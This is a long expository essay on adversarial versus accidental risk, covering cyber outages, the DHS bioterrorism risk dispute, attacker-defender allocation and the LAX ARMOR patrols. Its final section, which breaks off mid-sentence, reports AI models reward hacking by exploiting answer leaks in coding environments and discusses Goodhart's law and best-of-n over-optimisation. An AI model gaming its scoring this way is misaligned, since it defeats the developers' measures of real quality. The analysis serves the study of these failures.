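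The CrowdStrike outage also shows that safeguards can fail together without an attacker. The company's program for checking new files had an error that let the faulty one through. Earlier tests had not used the 21st piece of data in a way that would have exposed the problem. CrowdStrike also sent the file to all its customers at once, so the first crashes came too late to warn the others. An attacker would have had to find a way past each of these checks, but here ordinary mistakes happened to coincide. Companies release so many updates that even an unlikely combination of mistakes has many chances to occur.

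Each event was so large because thousands of organizations had installed the same supplier's program and trusted its updates, which let one failure reach them all. An attacker can exploit this dependence but doesn't create it. Not every attacker with such access tries to do as much damage as possible. In 2020, spies hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds that about 18,000 customers installed, but then broke into only about 100 companies and nine American government agencies.

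### Recovering from an accident and from an attack

The two events differed most in the repair. The CrowdStrike file left the data on each computer intact. Once the company had published instructions, a technician could usually fix a machine by deleting one file, although this often had to be done by hand at each machine. CrowdStrike also knew what had gone wrong and wanted to help.

NotPetya destroyed data permanently. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the attackers could not restore the files. Companies had to rebuild their systems while keeping the malware from spreading to the new ones. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, replaced or reinstalled its machines in ten days, but some staff worked for almost two months to restore its software. FedEx warned shareholders that its subsidiary TNT might never recover all its systems.

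Maersk's backups show how an attack can defeat precautions against accidents. The company had about 150 servers that each held a copy of the directory controlling access to its network. If one failed, the others could replace it, which is good protection when servers break down independently, but NotPetya wiped almost all of them together. According to *Wired*, one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected that server before the attack, and Maersk's recovery depended on that copy.

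It is less clear that malice raises the cost per affected machine. The estimated cost was about $6,000 per machine at Maersk, compared with $1,800 for the CrowdStrike outage worldwide. But Delta Air Lines, which reset about 40,000 servers by hand after the CrowdStrike update, put its losses at $500 million, or $12,500 per server. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while some of its competitors recovered much sooner. The cost depends heavily on what the machines do and how well a company has prepared, so comparing two events can't isolate the effect of intent.

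Slower recovery would make the tail heavier only if it raised the cost of large incidents by a bigger factor than the cost of small ones. That is plausible, because a company can restore a few lost machines from the rest of its network but has nothing to restore from if it loses every copy of its data at once. To test this, researchers would need recovery times for many malicious and accidental outages of different sizes, but the three loss databases mainly cover financial losses and the number of records affected.

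## The dispute over the US bioterrorism risk assessment

No bioterrorist attack has killed thousands of people, so planners can't estimate the risk of such an attack by fitting a curve to past cases. They have to build up the probability from judgements about each step of an attack. In 2004 a presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. DHS completed its first assessment in 2006 using a method engineers had developed for nuclear reactors, and critics objected that terrorists do not behave like reactor parts.

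### An event tree with terrorists in it

The method, probabilistic risk assessment, estimates risk by multiplying the chances of events along a chain by their consequences. In a reactor, a chain might run from a broken pipe to a pump that fails to start and then to a release of radiation. Engineers lay out all such chains in an event tree, in which each event branches into its possible outcomes and each full path through the branches is one scenario. If scenario s passes through k branches with probabilities p_1 to p_k and would kill C(s) people, then

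expected deaths = Σ p_1 · p_2 · … · p_k · C(s) (over all scenarios s)

Each probability can depend on what happened earlier in the scenario, so a tree can allow for safeguards that tend to fail together.

The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of a 2008 review, explains how DHS applied this to bioterrorism. DHS built a separate tree for each of 28 biological agents, the largest with 192,928 scenarios. A path could pass through 17 stages, of which five were chances for the authorities to detect or stop the attack and 12 were decisions by the terrorists, such as the choice of target. DHS asked experts for the probability of every outcome at every stage, including the terrorists' decisions, and then ranked the agents by expected deaths.

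### Treating a decision as a chance event

DHS had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. The council's committee concluded that DHS should not base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the flaws. The committee objected mainly that DHS had used the probabilities of terrorists' decisions as inputs, when the analysis should have calculated them. The chance that terrorists choose an option depends on how much damage it would do and how well the government has prepared for it. If an agent had turned out to be far deadlier than anyone had thought, the chance of terrorists choosing it would have stayed the same in the DHS model.

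This matters for spending. Suppose terrorists are equally likely to use either of two agents, each of which would kill 1,000 people, and a new treatment prevents 90% of the deaths from one of them. If those probabilities stay fixed, the treatment cuts expected deaths from 1,000 to 550. If the terrorists notice the treatment and switch to the other agent, expected deaths stay at 1,000.

In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the review, the committee offered three replacements. The simplest keeps the tree but assumes that the terrorists take whichever branch leads to the most expected damage. In the second, the government chooses its defences, the terrorists observe them and pick the most damaging attack, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has already prepared. The analyst looks for the defences that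 make the worst attack as mild as possible. The third uses game theory and solves the game many times with different random estimates of the damage, to see how often each decision is best.

The committee also found more ordinary faults. DHS tried to account for groups that keep attacking until the authorities stop them. If each further attack succeeds with probability 0.9, the average number of successful attacks is 10, but the formula in the DHS report gave 1.25. The committee doubted that any fixed formula would work, because the government's reaction to a first attack would change all the other probabilities. DHS also reported only each agent's share of the total risk, so its results would not have changed if a programme had cut the deaths from every agent to a third.

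### The department's reply and the 2008 assessment

DHS (2008) published a long rebuttal of the draft review. It admitted one mathematical mistake but said this had not affected the results. It replied to the main objection that its experts came from the intelligence community and had already considered what terrorists want when they estimated the probabilities. According to DHS, Stephen Pollock, a member of the council's committee, had defended this idea at a meeting in 2007. DHS also pointed out that a simpler analysis of the same agents, based on several weighted criteria, had confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities. But both analyses could still have missed how terrorists would respond to a new defence.

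DHS then criticized the alternatives for assuming that terrorists know which choices will cause the most deaths. It thought this unrealistic for a complicated attack, since the US government's own models could not always predict the consequences. An analyst would need to know what damage the terrorists *expect*, and DHS had no such data. The committee had accepted that its approach would overstate the risk, and considered this prudent.

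DHS's point is strongest for the technical steps of an attack, where a group may not know which choice would do the most damage. It is weaker for the choice between targets or agents when the government has visibly prepared for some of them, because terrorists don't need a computer model to avoid an agent for which the government has publicly bought a treatment.

The next assessment, in 2008, changed less than the committee wanted. DHS said it had already adopted several recommendations from the committee's 2007 interim report, which had called the method "adequate but incomplete". It replaced its way of calculating relative risk with one Pollock had helped develop, but still did not report absolute numbers. It left new models of terrorists' decisions to projects budgeted for fiscal year 2009. DHS promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to adopt all "credible,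 substantiated" recommendations in later updates.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, complained that DHS was still promoting expert guesses instead of models of how attackers decide. Gerald Brown had served on the council's committee.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Brown and Cox were replying to a 2010 article by Barry Ezell, Detlof von Winterfeldt and colleagues, *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. Ezell and von Winterfeldt had also supplied DHS with a survey of expert opinion for its rebuttal. Their article defended a formula that compresses the event tree into three factors:

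risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences of success

Analysts call the factors threat, vulnerability and consequence. Ezell and colleagues argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, for terrorism just as for natural hazards and engineered systems. A respectable theory of probability supports this view. If a tossed coin has landed but you haven't seen it, you can still give heads a probability of one half, even if someone else has seen it. A terrorist's decision is likewise uncertain to the analyst, whether or not it is random.

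Brown and Cox replied that terrorists, unlike coins, can react to the analyst's estimate. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the terrorists learn the ranking. They might avoid the top two because the defenders will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem too hard. They would then choose the third, and the ranking would be self-defeating because the attacks ranked most likely would never happen. Less confident terrorists might instead trust the defenders' analysis and attempt whichever attack it rates as most likely to succeed. The ranking would then be self-fulfilling, and a random ranking would be just as accurate.

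Both cases depend on what the terrorists can see. DHS classified its results, so a group could not read the ranking, but it might infer much of it from government spending.

Vulnerability, the formula's second factor, also depends on how the attacker chooses when to strike. Suppose the chance of success varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An attacker who strikes on a random day succeeds half the time. One who waits for a day when the chance is at least 0.9 succeeds 95% of the time, after an average wait of ten days. The defences are the same in both cases, so an analyst can't estimate the target's vulnerability without knowing how patient the attacker is.

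Past data can mislead for a similar reason. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, a defender has records of two types of attack but doesn't know that some of the attackers were much more skilled than others.

| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers, as the defender sees them | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

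Type B is easier for both groups, and type A has the higher overall success rate only because elite attackers usually chose it. The defender sees only the last row and so concludes that type A is the bigger weakness. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and everyone switches to B, about 49% of attacks succeed, rather than the 11% the defender expects. The example doesn't specify why elite attackers preferred the harder option. If they chose it because it does more damage, pushing them towards B could still be worthwhile.

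### An attacker who can do research first

Brown and Cox's central example works even if the defender's analysis stays secret. An attacker who cares only about success can carry out one of two plans. Both sides know that plan A succeeds with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6, and that either would kill 1 million people if it succeeded with no defences in place. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts each toll to 200,000.

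On these figures the attacker should choose B, so the best defence in a conventional analysis is to protect only against B. That reduces expected deaths from 600,000 to 60,000, while splitting the defence would reduce them only to 120,000.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. With probability 0.6 it will, and the attacker carries it out. With probability 0.4 it won't, and the attacker falls back on A, which still has a 0.3 chance. The expected number of lives saved is then

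defending only B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

splitting the defence: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Splitting the defence now saves 36,000 more lives. The table gives expected deaths under each defence. It also includes a case in which the attacker can research both plans and, as Brown and Cox assume, prefers A if both would work.

| Attacker can research | No defence | Defend only B | Defend both lightly | Chance of an attack |
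|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 | 100% |
| B only | 720,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 | 100% |
| A and B | 720,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 | 72% |

Without defences, research raises expected deaths by only a fifth. The chance that at least one plan works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.72. The same arithmetic applies to searching a system for weak points. But if the defender has protected only B, researching B triples expected deaths, and researching both plans raises them almost sixfold. Much of this added harm occurs because the defender left the other plan unprotected.

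The three-factor formula still holds in this example, but only if analysts estimate the factors together. Once the attacker can research B, B always succeeds when the attacker tries it. An analyst who correctly put the chances of attack at 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, but kept the original success rates, would expect 480,000 deaths without defences, when the correct figure is 720,000.

The example also doesn't refute Ezell and colleagues' claim about probability. A defender who knows that the attacker can research B can work out the 0.4 and 0.6 from present knowledge, as Brown and Cox do. But it does show that experts can't get these figures by judging which plan looks better today. They have to model what the attacker could learn before choosing. Sometimes this makes no difference. If research could only move B's chance of success to 0.4 or 0.8, and A's to 0.25 or 0.35, the attacker would choose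 B whatever the results, and defending only B would be right.

### When better information stops an attack

Brown and Cox also conclude that a better-informed attacker can pose less risk. An attacker who can research both plans has a 28% chance of discovering that neither would work, in which case no attack takes place. Brown and Cox call this the case with the lowest risk for the defender.

Measured by expected deaths, the attacker who can research both plans is not less dangerous. Without defences, the expected toll is 720,000, the same as when the attacker can research only B and more than when the attacker can research neither. The research prevents only attacks that would have failed, which helps the defender if failed attacks also do harm, for example by causing panic or an expensive reaction. If a successful attack does 1 unit of damage and a failed one does f, the expected damage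 is 0.6 + 0.4f without research and 0.72 when the attacker can research both plans. The better-informed attacker is then less dangerous if f is greater than 0.3.

Their practical advice does not depend on this result. They suggest that defenders look for weaknesses themselves, fix them, and let attackers know they have done so. An attacker who expects to find no weaknesses may not bother to plan an attack.

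### Putting probabilities on the attacker's reasoning

A defender often won't know what research the attacker can do. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad. In the table, that means defending lightly against both plans, which leaves at most 144,000 expected deaths, compared with up to 342,000 for defending only against B. It also makes the two plans equally deadly if they succeed. But it adds 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker can't do any research.

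Adversarial risk analysis, proposed by David Ríos Insua and colleagues in 2009, is a middle way between assuming the worst and asking experts to guess the attacker's choice. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) presents it as a remedy for the faults of both conventional risk analysis and game theory. Conventional analysis doesn't model the opponent's strategy. Standard game theory does, but it usually assumes that each side knows the other's beliefs and goals, which terrorists and spies try to hide.

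Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, divide the defender's uncertainty into three parts. The outcome may be uncertain even when both sides' actions are known. The defender is also unsure what the attacker wants, believes and has the resources to do. Finally, the defender doesn't know how the attacker makes decisions. The attacker might calculate carefully, follow a rule of thumb or choose almost at random.

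The defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible goals, beliefs and resources, then simulates the attacker. Each run draws one set of these and calculates what an attacker with those characteristics would do. After thousands of runs, the share of simulated attackers who choose an option is the estimate of its probability. The defender then picks the defence with the lowest expected loss. If the attacker can observe the defences, the defender has to repeat the simulation for each possible defence to account for attackers who switch targets. The probabilities of attack are therefore a result of the analysis, as the National Research Council wanted, and the defender does not have to assume that the attacker is perfectly informed.

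In Brown and Cox's example, suppose the defender thinks there is a probability q that the attacker can research B, and that otherwise the attacker can research neither plan. Expected deaths are 60,000 + 120,000q if the defender protects only B, and 120,000 + 24,000q if the defender protects both. The conventional recommendation to defend only B therefore leads to fewer expected deaths when q is below 0.625, even though the defender knows it might leave a gap.

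Earlier models, including Woo's insurance models, also derived the chances of attack from terrorists' preferences. Paté-Cornell and Guikema (2002), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*, made the probability of each type of attack proportional to its expected value to the terrorists, as American analysts judged it. With Brown and Cox's figures and no research, this rule gives A a probability of one third and B two thirds. Defending only B then leaves 140,000 expected deaths, while splitting the defence leaves 100,000. Splitting is better under this rule because the attacker's favourite option is never certain. Paté-Cornell and Guikema explain that this partly reflects the analysts' uncertainty about what terrorists value.

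Adversarial risk analysis is also hard to do, because the attacker may be trying to predict the defender, who is trying to predict the attacker. Each extra step requires more guesses about what one side thinks the other believes. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely reason more than two steps ahead, which gives analysts some reason to stop early. They admit that every version of the method takes considerable effort.

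The method still relies on expert judgement. Brown and Cox cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock to argue that experts predict the actions of foreign leaders and fighters slightly worse than chance. Experts may be no better at guessing what a terrorist group wants or can find out. DHS's complaint about missing data applies here too. But a decision doesn't always require a precise estimate. In the two-plan example, the experts need only judge whether the chance that the attacker can research B is above or below 62.5%.

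## Dividing defences between targets and the Los Angeles airport patrols

The dispute over the event tree was about how to estimate the chance of each attack. A defender of several sites can sometimes avoid that estimate by dividing defences so that the worst attack would do as little damage as possible, but such a plan works less well against accidents and natural hazards.

### Protecting sites against chance and against an attacker

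*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares planning against chance with planning against an attacker. In its simple model, a strike on an undefended site causes a known loss, and each unit of money spent there reduces that loss by a fixed amount. The defender should spend where a unit of money prevents the most expected loss if chance determines which site is hit, but should spread the money to make the largest remaining loss as small as possible if an attacker chooses the site.

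Suppose a strike would cause a loss of 100 at site A or 80 at site B, and each unit of defence reduces the loss by 10 at A or 20 at B. The defender has 5 units. If a flood is equally likely to strike either site, the defender spends 4 units on B, where each prevents twice as much loss, and the last unit on A, because 4 units are enough to remove the whole loss at B. A flood would then cause a loss of 90 at A or 0 at B, an average of 45, but an attacker would choose A and cause a loss of 90.

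A defender who expects an attacker reduces the highest loss first. The first 2 units go to A and reduce its loss to 80, the same as B's. The defender then splits the other 3 units so that the two losses stay equal. A unit reduces the loss half as much at A as at B, so A gets 2 and B gets 1. Both sites end up with a loss of 60.

Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, give the general rule. If site i would lose L_i and each unit of money reduces that by r_i, the defender spends

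x_i = (L_i − θ) / r_i

on every site where L_i is above a common level θ, and nothing on the others. The right θ is the one that uses up the budget. In the example, (100 − θ)/10 + (80 − θ)/20 = 5, so θ is 60.

| Plan | Spent on A and B | Loss at A | Loss at B | Average loss if chance picks the site | Loss if an attacker picks the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 and 0 | 100 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
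| Against chance | 1 and 4 | 90 | 0 | 45 | 90 |
| In proportion to potential loss | 2.8 and 2.2 | 72 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Against an attacker | 4 and 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Planners often divide money in proportion, but as Golany, Kaplan and colleagues point out, this is not the best plan for either threat.

Governments usually have to prepare for both attackers and chance disasters. Zhuang and Bier (2007) criticize the "all-hazards approach", which looks for protections that work in any emergency, because it doesn't explicitly consider how terrorists will respond. They propose a model for balancing protection against the two threats. In the example, the plan against chance has the lower expected loss if the probability that the threat is an attacker is below one third, and the plan against an attacker does if it is above one third. No compromise between the two plans has a lower expected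 loss than both of them.

With only one kind of resource, a bigger budget never requires the defender to take money away from a site, so protection can grow in stages. Golany and colleagues show that this can fail when there are two kinds of resource, which one might think of as guards and cameras. In their example, a single guard should protect the more valuable site. If two cameras are added, they should go to that site and the guard should move to the other one. Keeping the guard in place would make the worst loss 70% higher.

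### Randomized patrols

Unlike money, a patrol can't be split between two sites at once, so it has to divide its time. Stackelberg security games are a way to work out how it should. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy first, and the other observes it and responds. Here the defender commits to a probability of guarding each target. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching for a while, but doesn't know where the patrol will be on a given day, and attacks the target with the highest expected gain.

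Suppose an attack on terminal 1 would cost 10 and an attack on terminal 2 would cost 5, and a single patrol stops any attack it meets. If the patrol spends a share p of its time at terminal 1, the attacker can expect 10(1 − p) there and 5p at terminal 2. If the patrol tosses a coin each day, the attacker chooses terminal 1 and expects 5. If it always guards terminal 1, the attacker chooses terminal 2 and again expects 5. The defender does best by making the terminals equally attractive:

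10(1 − p) = 5p, so p = 2/3

The attacker can then expect only 3.3 at either terminal. If the threat were instead random fires, equally likely in both terminals, a patrol that could put them out should always stay at terminal 1, which would cut the average loss to 2.5.

The best patrol odds are proportional to the losses when there are two terminals, but not generally when there are more. If a third terminal worth 5 is added, patrolling in proportion to the losses lets the attacker cause an expected loss of 5 at terminal 1. Guarding terminal 1 for 60% of the time and each of the others for 20% reduces the highest expected loss the attacker can cause to 4.

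Random patrols don't help if the attacker can see the patrol before striking. Such an attacker would wait until the patrol was at terminal 2 and then do 10 units of damage at terminal 1.

### The system at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport started using ARMOR, a program that researchers at the University of Southern California had built on this theory. It schedules checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in the terminals. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes how it works. Security experts estimate what each side would gain or lose from an attack on each target, with and without a guard present. They can enter several types of attacker, each with its own preferences and probability. The program calculates the best probability of guarding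 each target and uses these probabilities to draw a random schedule. By January 2009, officers at its checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles.

The earlier schedules were easy to predict. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), the police used to run one checkpoint a day, leave it in place all day, and move it between roads in a fixed, repeating order. An attacker who watched for long enough could work out which roads would have no checkpoint.

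Other agencies have since adopted similar systems, including the US Coast Guard, wildlife patrols in Uganda and the federal air marshals, who ride on passenger flights (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, *Stackelberg Security Games*, 2018).

### What the evaluations measured

Much of the evidence for ARMOR comes from simulations. In Jain and colleagues' tests, three dog units following the program's schedule protected the terminals better than six that chose terminals at random with equal odds. But the tests used the program's own estimates of gains and losses and its assumption of a perfectly rational attacker. The program picks the schedule that does best under those assumptions, so it could not have done worse than a random schedule with the same number of dog units. The tests show how large the advantage is if the model is right, but they don't check whether the model is right.

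The team also simulated attackers who watched the checkpoints for up to 100 days and looked for patterns. These attackers did more damage against schedules that resembled the old ones, including one that was random except that no road had a checkpoint two days running.

Experiments with people tested the assumption that attackers act rationally. Taylor and colleagues describe a computer game in which paid volunteers tried to steal treasure from pirates, who stood in for the airport police. Some volunteers knew exactly how often the pirates guarded each spot, and others knew nothing about this. In every version, ARMOR's method protected the treasure better than guarding every spot equally often. Methods that exploited people's typical mistakes did better still against some players. However, the volunteers were not terrorists and had only a small payment at stake.

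Officers at the checkpoints recorded 4 drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008. Jain and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions, because a larger security budget had also allowed the police to run several checkpoints at once. Drug offences are also a poor proxy for terrorism. Even a count of terrorists caught would be hard to interpret, because it would leave out those the checkpoints deterred.

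The other evidence is professional opinion. Police chiefs praised the system, outside experts called it a key part of the airport's defences, and officers chose not to change its schedules.

Nobody compared the risk of an attack with and without ARMOR. A proper trial would alternate between old and new schedules for months at a time while everything else stayed the same. Jain and colleagues rejected this partly because attackers who saw the schedules alternate would behave differently than if they faced only one. Taylor and colleagues add that switching off a security system to test it may be unethical. They also acknowledge that no evaluation had measured the system's cost, any delays for travellers, or deterrence, since nobody can count the attacks that people decided against.

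Patrol systems are easier to test where offences are common. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports field experiments on the Los Angeles Metro, where a related system schedules patrols against fare evasion and crime as well as terrorism. The U.S. Coast Guard tested its own system in Boston and found that predictable patterns disappeared and patrols visited valuable sites more often. These findings describe the patrols and do not show whether attacks became less likely.

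### Attackers who make mistakes

The standard calculation assumes that the attacker always picks the best reply. Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues (2009), in *Effective solutions for real world Stackelberg games*, objected that human attackers have limited information and reasoning ability.

This doesn't matter in the two-terminal example. Both terminals offer the attacker an expected gain of 3.3, and the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss, so even a confused attacker does 3.3 units of damage on average. The defender is more exposed when the two sides value targets differently. Suppose the attacker still values the terminals at 10 and 5, but a successful attack on terminal 2 would do 50 units of damage to the defender. The standard solution still guards terminal 1 two thirds of the time, which leaves the attacker indifferent between the terminals. The calculation assumes that an indifferent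 attacker chooses the terminal that is better for the defender, which gives an expected loss of 3.3. If the attacker chooses terminal 2 instead, the expected loss is 33.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that this weakness is normal. If the defender's best plan involves randomizing, then in almost every game the attacker has an equally good reply that leaves the defender worse off. Games in which one side's gain is the other's loss are an exception. The defender can usually avoid the problem, with a small increase in expected loss, by moving slightly away from the point where the attacker is indifferent. In the example, guarding terminal 1 for 60% of the time makes the attacker clearly prefer it and raises the expected loss only from 3.3 to 4.

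That fix works only if the attacker reliably picks the more rewarding terminal. If the attacker picks the less rewarding terminal one time in six, the defender can't get the expected loss below 8.3, whatever odds it sets for guarding each terminal. An attacker who chooses completely at random is less of a problem, because the defender can guard terminal 2 all the time and limit the expected loss to 5.

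Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, found the same pattern in simulated computer networks that defenders protect with decoys. In their model, an attacker chooses target j with a probability proportional to e^(λU_j), where U_j is the attacker's expected gain from that target. When λ is 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the attacker comes closer to always choosing the target with the highest expected gain. The attacker did the most damage at a λ of about 0.5, when its choices were still moderately random.

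Defences that allowed for mistakes gave the defender results 46% to 175% better than the standard solution, even when the defender had misjudged the attacker. Most of the advantage came from ties, where the attacker has no preference between targets. Real networks contain identical machines, and the standard solution assumes the attacker will choose whichever one is best for the defender. Ties seem to matter less at the airport. Taylor and colleagues tried three assumptions about how an indifferent attacker chooses between terminals, including the worst case, and the results for the dog patrols hardly differed.

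### Unknown payoffs

Nobody knows what terrorists would gain from attacking each target, so the police have to rely on experts' estimates. If the estimates are wrong, patrolling by the calculated odds can be worse than choosing a terminal by coin toss. In the original two-terminal example, suppose an attack on terminal 2 is really worth 10, the same as one on terminal 1. If the patrol spends two thirds of its time at terminal 1, the attacker can expect to gain 6.7 at terminal 2, compared with 5 under a coin toss.

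Taylor and colleagues accept that errors in the estimates can change the best schedule arbitrarily. In their main test, they multiplied all the defender's losses from successful attacks by four, and the schedules stayed almost the same. This is a mild test because it leaves the ranking of the targets unchanged, and misjudging one target relative to the others would be the more serious mistake.

Sinha, Fang and colleagues describe several remedies, including planning for a range of possible values and learning attackers' preferences from past attacks. Learning works much better for poaching and fare evasion, where offences are frequent, than for terrorism.

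Attackers may not know the payoffs either. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, models attackers who dislike uncertainty about what they will gain. In simulations using data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, more cautious attackers spread their attacks over more targets, so the best patrol plan changed too. Planning for a strike on the single most rewarding target puts patrols in the wrong places against such attackers.

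### Deterrence and displacement

An attacker can also choose not to attack. Suppose the attacker counts the effort of planning an attack on either of the two original terminals as a loss of 4. If the patrol tosses a coin to choose which terminal to guard, an attack still brings a net gain of 1. If the patrol guards terminal 1 two thirds of the time, an attack brings a net loss, so a rational attacker stays away and the expected damage falls from 5 to 0. Earthquakes can't be deterred, so stronger buildings reduce the damage they do but not how often they happen.

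Keohane and Zeckhauser, in *Ecology of Terror Defense*, argue that the threat of retaliation, the main form of deterrence in the Cold War, can't play the same role against terrorists. Patrols instead deter attackers by making failure more likely, which works only if attackers know about them. Television and newspapers covered ARMOR, and security experts counted the publicity as a benefit. Publicity doesn't weaken the schedule because the calculation already assumes that attackers know the odds of a patrol.

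However, an attacker who gives up on one target may choose another. Taylor and colleagues argue that ARMOR has succeeded if it drives attackers elsewhere, because its purpose is to protect one airport. The benefit to the country as a whole may be much smaller. Suppose the attacker could gain 4.5 by attacking an unguarded railway station, with the same planning cost of 4. The net gain of 0.5 is less than the airport offers under a coin toss but better than staying away. Better patrols at the airport, which reduce the best result there from 5 to 3.3, would therefore send the attacker to the station. If the public loses 4.5 in that attack, the patrols have reduced its loss only from 5 to 4.5, although the loss recorded at the airport would fall to zero. If the public loses 20, the patrols have increased its loss.

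Taylor and colleagues cite an analysis in which the risk researcher Vicki Bier concludes that a defender should sometimes leave a target unguarded to avoid pushing attackers towards a more valuable one.

### Lowering the worst case

An attacker who can compare targets will usually cause the worst loss that the defences still allow. In the example with sites A and B, if the defender plans for a random hazard, that hazard causes a loss of 90 half the time and no loss otherwise, but an attacker causes a loss of 90 every time. Planning for an attacker reduces the largest possible loss from 90 to 60, but the defender gives up the chance of no loss.

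With many sites, this kind of planning can remove the extreme tail. Suppose the potential losses at 6,300 sites follow a power law with a = 1.4, and money reduces losses equally well everywhere. About 10 sites would lose more than 100 times the threshold, and the largest would typically lose about 500 times the threshold. Reducing all of these to 100 times the threshold removes roughly a tenth of the total potential loss, so a hazard that strikes at random does about a tenth less damage on average. The damage from an attacker who picks the worst site falls by about four-fifths. The power law now stops at 100 times the threshold, so its exponent no longer describes the largest losses.

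This limit applies only to the targets and attack methods that the defender has considered. It also assumes that each attack hits one site, whereas NotPetya wiped almost all of Maersk's directory servers at once.

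## AI models trained against an imperfect score

Training an AI model is also a search, and it can find weak points in a scoring system even though nobody intends any harm. Developers can rarely measure exactly what they want from a model, such as helpful answers or reliable code, so they use a proxy, which is a score they can measure instead. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs, a program scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more common. If a scoring error gives a bad output a high score, training makes it more common too.

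*Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training models for several kinds of task at once, reports that some of its coding environments contained copies of the answers, for example in old build folders and software archives. In one early run, the model exploited these leaks in 12% of its attempts at one set of tasks, but in 43% of the attempts that earned a reward. An attempt that used a leak was therefore about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one that did not. If each round of training simply taught the model to imitate its rewarded attempts, and that ratio stayed the same, the share of attempts using leaks would rise from 12% to 43%, then 80%, then 96% over three rounds.

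The team removed the leaks it had found and protected the test files against tampering. Training then reinforces whatever exploits remain, much as a terrorist group switches to a target the government has not yet protected.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the law and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

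David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways a proxy can fail, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates one with a basketball team that picks players by height alone, and the table extends that example to the other three.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Basketball example | Needs a second agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
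| Regressional | The proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated | The tallest applicants are not the best players | No |
| Extremal | The correlation breaks down at extreme values | The tallest people alive often have illnesses that stop them playing | No |
| Causal | Changing the proxy does not change the goal | Thick soles make players taller but no better | No |
| Adversarial | Someone else games the proxy | Applicants who know the rule lie about their height | Yes |

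Training can run into the first three problems even if the model has no idea that a score exists.

### When the highest score is mostly error

The simplest way to use a score is to generate n outputs and keep the one with the highest score, which is known as best-of-n selection. Suppose each output's score U is its true value V plus an independent error X:

U = V + X

How good the winner is then depends on the tail of X. In the table, V follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error follows either the same bell curve or a power law that starts at 1 and has an a of 1.4.

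| Outputs to choose from | Top score, bell-curve error | Winner's true value | Top score, power-law error | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 35 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 935 | 0.003 |

When the scoring error follows a bell curve, about half of the top-scoring output's score reflects its true quality, and a longer search finds better outputs. If the error follows a power law instead, the top-scoring output is of roughly average quality, and its score contains an enormous error. Searching longer then finds outputs with higher scores but lower true value.

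An output can get an extreme score because its true value is high or because the error in its score is large. On this bell curve, an error of 4 is 33 times rarer than an error of 3, so an output with a very high score probably has a high true value. Under the power law, an error of 101 is only about 2% rarer than an error of 100, so an extra point of true value barely improves an output's chance of scoring highest.

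*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for cases where the true value has an upper limit. As n grows, the winner's value approaches that limit if the error follows a bell curve, levels off above the average if the error has an exponential tail, and falls back to the average if the error follows a power law or a lognormal. The error's tail also has to be heavier than the true value's. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when a power-law error meets this condition, score and value are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

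Ordinary tests can miss the problem because developers usually check average accuracy. When n is 64, the selected output comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time, so a fault confined to that 1% can spoil the selection while hardly changing the average.

### A penalty for straying from the original model

Developers know that their scores contain errors, so they often penalize a model for moving away from the version they started with. The usual penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If Q is the original model's probability for an output and P is the new model's, then

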